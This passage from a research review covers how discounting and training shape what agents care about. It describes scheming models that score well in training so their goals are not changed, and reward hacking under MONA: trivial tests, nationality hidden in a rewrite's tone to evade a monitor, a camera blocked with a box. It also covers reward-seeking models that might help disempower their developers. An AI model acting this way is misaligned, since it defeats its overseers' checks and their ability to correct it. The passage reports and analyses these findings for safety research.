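| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random probes varied widely, but edits based on trained probes clearly worked better. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps, and they appeared in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. These results are good evidence for the first and third conditions.

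The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network begins to represent an obvious route, then abandons it for a longer one when the first is blocked. This switch looks like evaluation, but the examples don't show what score, if any, the network gives each route.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plans predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that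 the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action in 86.3 per cent of cases.

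The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets, and extends them one square at a time until they meet. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. These spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to Q values, because they carry information back from good and bad outcomes and determine which of the competing moves the network chooses. But the numbers don't estimate return, because they reflect neither the game's penalty of 0.1 per step nor any discount. With that penalty, the total reward for a 20-step path is 1 lower than for a 10-step path that achieves the same thing. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path finishes connecting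 the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

An observer who fitted a reward function to the agent's moves would probably infer a penalty for each step. The agent does act as if steps were penalised, but this comes from the speed of its search, and the score includes no such penalty. The agent's behavioural objective therefore differs from the function its network uses.

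The network also has a critic, which must account for path length to predict return. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network's estimate of return depends on path length, but the separate mechanism that chooses paths doesn't. Finding a good estimate of return inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it to choose.

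Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function. It clearly builds, rejects and selects plans, but it is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective, because part of its preference lies in how the search runs. Directions also compete at each square, and the researchers don't identify a single number that scores a whole plan. The network therefore has something like a grader, but the evidence doesn't favour either one overall score or a sum of rewards.

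The score isn't Markov in the board alone, either. The erasure experiment shows that the network also relies on plans stored from earlier steps, so the same board could lead to different choices after different histories. This is true even though the whole Sokoban board is visible and the best move therefore depends only on the current position. The board and the network's memory together form a Markov state.

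Both teams studied an architecture whose memory is laid out like the game board, which makes plans easier to represent and find. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starts. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

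### Several drives in a maze network

A network trained to find cheese in mazes may also not grade plans with a single score. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Ulisse Mini, Turner and co-workers reported in 2023 that the network pursued several goals depending on the context. They found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese and could partly redirect the network by editing them.

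This is evidence that more than one influence affects the network's choices, but those influences might still feed into one score. An agent could add a number for closeness to the cheese to a number for closeness to the corner, and the larger number would determine where it goes in each maze. Alternatively, separate parts of the network could each push towards an action without anything comparing plans. The editing experiments show that the cheese channels affect actions, but they don't distinguish between these explanations, and they provide little evidence about whether the network adds up rewards over time.

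### Value signals and fitted utilities in language models

Language models can track value in simple tasks described in their input. Can Demircan and co-workers reported in 2024 that Llama 3 70B could learn small reinforcement learning tasks from its input, without any change to its weights. They split the model's internal activity into simpler components and found some that closely matched the one-step error δ. Altering these components affected the model's value estimates, which suggests that the model used them.

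The formula for δ is additive and Markov, so this finding is evidence that a language model can do that kind of calculation. But the tasks had clearly marked states and rewards, and tracking how a learner would respond to them can help a model predict the text. The finding doesn't show that the model uses the same calculation to choose its own plans when it writes code or answers a question. A match with δ also doesn't establish a single discount rate, as the dopamine neurons with different rates show.

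Mantas Mazeika and co-workers (2025) instead fitted utilities to language models' choices. They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, and gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. The fit improved as models became more capable, so one scale could summarise more of their choices. Linear probes could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity.

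The good fit suggests that a model's stated preferences are consistent enough for one function to describe them. It doesn't show that the model uses such a function, for the same reason that a fitted γ doesn't show that an agent discounts. The probes give more direct evidence, but a probe can find information that the network never uses. The fitted utilities are mostly for single outcomes, so they provide little evidence about whether a model adds up the parts of a plan. However, Mazeika and co-workers reported that more capable models valued intermediate situations more in line with the outcomes those situations led to, as a value function would.

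They also asked about sums of money now or later, and found that a hyperbolic curve described GPT-4o's answers well. If that curve holds up, a single constant discount rate doesn't describe those answers. However, a model trained on human writing could reproduce people's roughly hyperbolic discounting when asked about money without discounting that way when it plans its own work.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the preferences language models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Forcing a model to choose between two outcomes can also make it appear to prefer one when it would otherwise call them equal. If small changes in wording change how a model ranks the outcomes, the fitted function describes the model's answers to one questionnaire and can't be assumed to guide its behaviour elsewhere.

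Instability doesn't rule out a single internal grading function, since a model might use one but represent differently worded options as different outcomes. Interventions like those on the Sokoban networks would be more informative. If a model grades plans with one function, changing its internal estimate of an outcome should change its choices about every plan that leads to that outcome, whatever the task or wording. If it relies on separate tendencies, the same change should affect only some of those choices.

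## Whether the training discount limits how far ahead a trained agent cares

Training an agent with γ = 0.99 in episodes of 200 steps does not guarantee that the finished agent will be indifferent to what happens next year. An indifferent agent would be safer, because it would have no reason to give up reward today for influence later. The training program sets the discount within an episode and when the episode ends, but nobody directly sets how far ahead the network's learned goal extends. A network without a single goal may look further ahead in some situations than in others.

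### Where the discount stops

γ reduces the weight of rewards within an episode. At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away still has a weight of 0.13. A reward in the next episode has a weight of zero whatever γ is, because the program calculates each return from one episode alone. Bootstrapping at a time limit adds an estimate of what would have followed if the episode had continued, but nothing that actually happens in the next episode affects it. Language models usually train with γ = 1, so for them the end of the episode is the only limit.

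Giving later rewards zero weight in training does not penalize an agent for caring about them. Suppose an agent collects coins in 100-step episodes, and nothing it does in one episode affects the next. An agent that wants coins only in this episode and one that wants coins for all time will act the same way, earn the same reward and receive the same updates. Training can separate them only if they act differently, for example if the agent can bury a coin for the next episode. Burying the coin reduces the current episode's reward, so the update discourages it.

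The training discount can also differ from the agent's own discount within an episode. The workshop's repair policy is best over a wide range of discount factors, so an agent that learned it at γ = 0.8 need not itself discount future rewards at 0.8.

An agent can also think about the future without caring about it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model predicting the next move in a chess game may have to work out the opponent's replies several moves ahead, even if it cares only about the accuracy of that one prediction.

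### Carlsmith's two routes past the episode

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* defines an episode as the stretch of calendar time over which training updates are sensitive to an action's consequences. This may differ from what is labeled an episode in the training code. Carlsmith describes two ways a model could come to care about what happens after the episode ends.

On the first route, the goal arises by itself and happens to coincide with high reward. A model trained to collect gold coins might come to want them for all time before it knows it is in training. A model trained to do science might develop a general curiosity about the universe after learning that it is in training. Either model might then realise that developers will change its goal if it scores badly, and so pursue reward now to keep the goal for later.

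Carlsmith's main reason to expect this is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still care whether somebody solves it after its time is up. A model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, and a goal limited in those units need not end on any particular date. A model that starts with a mix of impulses might also reflect on them and settle on a long-term goal, as some people do. Carlsmith is wary of this comparison because many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

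The main reason to doubt that training produces a goal that extends beyond the episode is that updates never directly favour such a goal, and they penalise it whenever it reduces reward. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a problem scores badly if it spends them writing an appeal for someone to solve it within the next century. Developers can also offer a model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and train it not to choose the later ones. This works best before the model understands its training. Afterwards, a model that wants coins for all time might take the immediate ones so that training doesn't change its goal.

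On the second route, training lengthens the goal's horizon because a longer horizon raises reward. Suppose a model has a short-term curiosity that sometimes distracts it from its task. Training could remove the curiosity, or extend it so far into the future that the model performs well on every task to protect that curiosity.

Gradient descent changes a network in tiny steps, so it could lengthen a model's horizon only if each small extension raised reward. Carlsmith doubts that each would, since curiosity with a slightly longer horizon gives the model little reason to protect itself from modification. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to his brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out that training could lengthen the horizon this way, because intuitions about what small steps can reach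 are unreliable in a space with so many dimensions.

The first route requires less, because training only has to fail to separate two goals, while the second route needs a continuous path from one goal to the other. Both are arguments about what could happen, and neither includes a measurement of how often it does.

### The case for short-sighted agents

Some researchers have proposed making agents deliberately myopic, so that they place no value on anything after the current step. *Open Problems with Myopia* explains that this could discourage deception, because an agent that deceives its developers usually gives up some reward now for more later, which a myopic agent would never do. For instance, a myopic agent that imitates people would not imitate them badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier.

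In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski argues that learning tends to favour myopia anyway, while describing the ideas as very rough intuitions. Suppose a network could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. The first update would weaken whatever caused the worse answer. The second would strengthen whatever answered the easy question well, which may be a different part of the network. Parts that benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it therefore gain influence relative to the part that caused it. Reinforcement learning counteracts this by passing credit back through time, but discounting limits how far back the credit goes and so acts as a soft episode boundary.

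This argument weakens if one structure inside the network both sets up the easy question and answers it, since that structure then gets the whole benefit. Demski also notes that a network that searches internally for good options could give short-sighted answers throughout training while holding longer-term values, so training that ignores the future doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent.

An agent that counts only its immediate reward may still act as if it cared about later rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it, unless it reasons that its earlier self thinks exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its earlier self probably pressed too, and its total for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its total is 0. So it refrains, although it places no value on the next episode.

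Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose that after step 1,000 pressing causes a loss of 10 for every agent, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it puts the chance that it is past step 1,000 above 10 per cent, the expected loss exceeds the gain of 1. An agent unsure whether it is still in training could reason similarly about deception.

A myopic agent can also have a bad myopic goal. The goal "never press the button" concerns only the present step, and any sequence of actions fits some goal of this kind. According to the post, the most worrying version, a model that just wants to do well at training, is unlikely to arise in practice.

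How much the button arguments matter depends on whether training produces agents that reason this way. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* replies that policy gradient methods reward pressing the button if training includes similar situations. The commenter expects a different result when developers select among whole policies, and an experiment supports that expectation.

### Cooperation at a discount factor of zero

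Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether agents trained with γ = 0 stay short-sighted. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return when γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0 the agent should defect every time, although it then gets −1/2 per step instead of the 0 it would get by always cooperating.

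The agent's policy had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. When trained with a simple policy gradient method at γ = 0, the agent almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, in which several agents learned in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, the program replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, based on each agent's reward on the last of those steps. It also varied their learning rates.

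With this outer loop, agents often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short, even though the inner learning rule still had γ = 0. An agent that usually cooperates tends to have cooperated on the previous step, so its reward tends to be higher when the program compares agents. The program then copies that agent. This can happen even when the interval is a single step. A different outer loop, which used a policy gradient to maximise total reward over the interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

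Cooperation also appeared without an outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 and random exploration on 10 per cent of steps kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that mostly cooperates has usually just cooperated, so cooperating usually earns it 0. For the same reason, defecting usually earns −1/2 while the agent mostly defects. The agent can't see its previous action, so its value estimates mix these cases and can end up about equal for the two actions.

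As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most settings, though it still reached 20 per cent with ten agents and one-step intervals.

The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster. Making users easier to predict raises accuracy just as improving the predictions does.

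These results refute the claim that setting γ = 0 in the learning rule is enough to prevent behaviour that increases later rewards. They provide no evidence that the agents cared about those rewards, since a policy consisting of one number cannot represent a goal or a plan. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best results over a month also selects on consequences that no single update took into account, though over far fewer rounds than in the experiment.

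*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes giving the same test to language models, preferably by training them on it with γ = 0. Results from just describing the game in a prompt would be hard to interpret, because a model that cooperated might only be imitating a far-sighted person.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

A purely myopic agent is useless for most long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep γ = 0 but add a second reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximises

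r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action actually leads to.

In the workshop, an overseer could add approval of 16 (0.8 times the value of a good machine) for repairing a worn machine and nothing for running it. Repairing then totals −1 + 16 = 15 and running totals 6, so an agent with γ = 0 repairs the machine. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent finds the best policy for the original task if the approval equals the value of what follows under the best policy. If it equals the value of what follows under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't make behaviour short-sighted, but the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer's approval.

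MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Ordinary training reinforces an early step that makes a later cheat possible. Under MONA, the overseer has to approve of the early step itself, so the overseer doesn't need to recognise the cheat as long as the step that prepares for it doesn't look especially useful. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

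In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Training rewarded valid, correct tests and code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both results held on average over ten runs.

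In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

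The third was a grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.01. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this. An agent that optimised one step at a time, with accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to solve the task, but at some planning horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

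The programming result depends partly on the overseer. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, the podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out that trivial tests can be correct, so rewarding correctness alone would not discourage them. Lindner replied that the language model grading the tests probably also favoured more thorough ones, as a person would. MONA's developers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

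### What MONA costs and where it fails

Under MONA, the overseer's foresight limits the agent's. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding it. They intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring for reward hacking is a better first step.

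The protection disappears if approval depends on an action's actual consequences. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model did with the rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, even though it still optimised one step at a time.

Richard Ngo has argued that imagined consequences can cause the same problem. Filan recounts Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the imagined book contains propaganda that the overseer finds persuasive or expects to sell well, the overseer may approve a first paragraph that leads towards it. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that hiding the propaganda from the overseer protects against manipulation but worsens the overseer's guidance, because it makes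 the book's effects harder to predict. Lindner's case for MONA rests on the expectation that preparations for a cheat will usually look odd and earn less approval than ordinary work. That seems reasonable when the preparation is blocking a camera, but less so when it is writing a persuasive paragraph.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that listed the expected answer to each test, and a model can flatter a user in one reply. Designers can make the steps smaller, but an overseer then has more steps to judge.

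Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that optimises over the next M steps. It can count nearby rewards almost in full and cut off everything beyond the limit, whereas a low γ reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. Rewards beyond the limit still have an indirect effect, because they shape the actions the agent will take within those M steps.

The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent's objective gives it no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The theorem doesn't cover what the network has learned. The paper acknowledges that a model may already have tendencies that lead it to cheat over several steps, and that MONA only avoids rewarding those tendencies.

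### Choices that training never offered

Suppose an agent trained at γ = 0.9 can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a reward of 2. Waiting is better for delays of up to six steps and worse for longer ones. If training includes many such choices with many different delays, and the agent learns them well, γ predicts the delay at which it will switch from waiting to taking the smaller reward. But if training includes only delays of 2 and 20 steps, an agent that switches anywhere between them does equally well. Training then doesn't determine what the agent will choose at a delay of ten steps, and it is an even weaker guide to how the agent will treat a benefit that arrives a year after training ends.

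Recent work has applied this point to models that pursue reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes several motivations that can each produce the behaviour training favours most. These include seeking influence over how the deployed model behaves, seeking something else that this influence would bring, and a mix of other drives. In February 2026, Redwood Research argued that a reward-seeking model may respond to distant incentives, even though only local ones shaped it. For example, a rival country could promise to reward the model later for helping to disempower its developers. A model that wants reward and believes the promise might accept, even if every training episode lasted an hour.

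A model's goals can also change during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that an ambitious goal might first appear when someone gives the model an unusually ambitious task, or when the model concludes that seeking reward no longer makes sense because training is over. These arguments describe possible models and don't establish how common such models are.

Changing what a model believes could help to distinguish these motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting beliefs to measure whether a model seeks reward. A similar test of how far ahead a model cares could vary its beliefs about when a benefit will arrive, including dates after the episode ends, and check whether its choices change. But Carlsmith's warning about coins applies here too, because a model that cares about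 the distant future and suspects a test has a reason to take the immediate reward.
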